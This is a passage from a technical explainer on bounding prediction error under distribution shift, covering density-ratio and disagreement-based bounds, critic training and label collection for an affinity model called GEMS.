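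In high dimensions the bound becomes useless. For 99% coverage, the limit is 100ε × M/p(x), where M is the highest density of the new inputs and p(x) is the training density at x. Even if both distributions are the same standard Gaussian in d dimensions, M/p(x) is about e^(d/2) at a typical input. With ε = 0.0001, the limit already exceeds 1 in ten dimensions, and it is about 10²³ for a complex with 40 atoms and 117 free coordinates.

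Most of this looseness comes from replacing r(x) by its maximum. If we keep r(x), the same proof shows that the loss is at most 100ε × w(x) with a probability of at least 99%. Without a shift, w(x) is 1 and the bound is again 0.01. But this version requires the density ratio, which is hard to estimate, and the NLL alone gives only p(x).

The bound also fails if the learned density q(x) is too high. The second step no longer holds when q(x) replaces p(x), because the mean loss was measured under p. If q(x) is at most C times p(x) everywhere, the failure probability is at most CMε/t, but an NLL that is too low by 10 corresponds to a C of about 22,000. Complexity bias causes such errors. A learned density that is too low only makes the limit looser.

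### Bounds from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg bound a classifier's error on a new distribution without estimating any density. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the first on training inputs and disagree with it on new, unlabelled ones. They assume that the first classifier's error rises no more from the training inputs to the new ones than its disagreement with the critic does.

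Let E be the first classifier's error rate on held-out training data, and let D_old and D_new be the shares of old and new inputs on which the critic disagrees with it. The error on the new distribution is exactly the error on the old one plus the increase in disagreement between the classifier and the true labels. If the critic's increase is at least as large, the new error is at most

E + D_new − D_old,

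plus a margin for sampling. With E = 5%, D_old = 2% and D_new = 30%, the bound is 33%. For 5,000 inputs from each distribution, the margin at 99% confidence is 4.8 percentage points, which raises the bound to about 38%.

The main assumption is that the critic finds at least as much extra disagreement as the true labels would produce. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to disagree with the classifier, while the true labels are not chosen to make it fail. Their critics are linear functions of the classifier's features or of its class scores. Using the class scores restricts the critic more, which gives a tighter bound but makes the assumption less likely to hold.

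The assumption fails most clearly after domain-adversarial training, which makes features from the two distributions hard to tell apart. The critic then can't differ from the classifier on the new inputs without also differing on the old ones, even if the classifier is wrong on many of the new inputs.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how the critic learns where the old and new inputs overlap. The original method rewards the critic there for both agreeing and disagreeing, which can make it more pessimistic than necessary. *ODD* uses a classifier to estimate the overlap and reduces the reward for disagreement within it. The table shows the paper's comparison on image and text datasets, using bounds designed for 99% confidence. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the bound held, then the mean absolute difference between predicted and true accuracy. ATC (average thresholded confidence)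 is an earlier method that estimates accuracy from the confidence of the model being evaluated.

| Method | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 100% / 0.284 | 100% / 0.189 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, class scores | 98.9% / 0.153 | 75.0% / 0.088 |
| Mishra and Liu, features | 98.9% / 0.254 | 93.3% / 0.166 |
| Mishra and Liu, class scores | 93.4% / 0.119 | 73.3% / 0.074 |
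| ATC | 28.6% / 0.066 | 20.0% / 0.083 |

The new method gives tighter bounds in every comparison, but they hold less often. With class scores and ordinary training, they failed in 6.6% of cases, well above the intended 1%. The original method with features is the safest choice for a user who wants a warning, but its bound is typically off by 28 percentage points, so the user would reject many adequate classifiers.

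A critic can't be trained to maximize disagreement directly, so training uses a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, a critic can optimize this substitute perfectly and still miss the largest disagreement, which makes the bound too low. The paper's replacement for the substitute found the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. The resulting bounds were more reliable, but when the permitted failure rate was small, they still failed more often than permitted.

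*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) estimates the new error by reweighting labelled examples, without recovering the whole density ratio. It chooses weights that are as equal as possible while matching selected averages of the new inputs, such as the share in each of ten ranges of every variable. The choice of averages matters because, for example, inputs at −1 and 1 have the same mean as inputs at −2 and 2, but a classifier could be right on the first pair and wrong on the second. The paper's error bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on both distributions, which nobody can measure without labels for the new inputs.

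These methods estimate or bound an average over the new distribution, so a chemist can't use them to decide which complexes to distrust. The critic would also be difficult to apply to GEMS, because two affinity predictions can differ by any amount, whereas two classifiers can disagree on at most 100% of inputs. If the new complexes vary in a direction that is constant in the training data, a linear critic's predictions could differ from GEMS's without limit along that direction. The bound would then be infinite unless the user also restricted how fast the critic's predictions can change.

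### When to abstain and when to collect labels

A user with a new, unlabelled population can decide as follows:

1. Abstain on every input whose NLL is above the highest calibration NLL. If the population's mean NLL is unusually low, treat the whole population as unfamiliar.
2. Train a classifier to separate the remaining inputs from the calibration inputs, and calculate the effective sample size from its weights.
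3. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, or the effective sample size is below about 60, do not rely on the old calibration data. Abstain until there are labels from the new population.
4. Otherwise, use weighted conformal limits and abstain wherever the limit is larger than the error one can tolerate.

The figure of 60 is a rule of thumb based on the 59 unweighted examples needed for a limit with 95% coverage and 95% confidence.

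Collecting labels is often the better option, because a few dozen can replace the assumptions. If 29 randomly chosen complexes from a new family all have errors below the envelope, the violation rate in that family is below 10% with 95% confidence. A chemist who wants to allow for one violation needs 46 complexes and must choose that sample size before seeing the results. If the envelope fails the test, the largest error among 59 random complexes gives a new limit for the family. The sample must come from the complexes the chemist intends to use GEMS on, and a second unfamiliar family needs its own sample.
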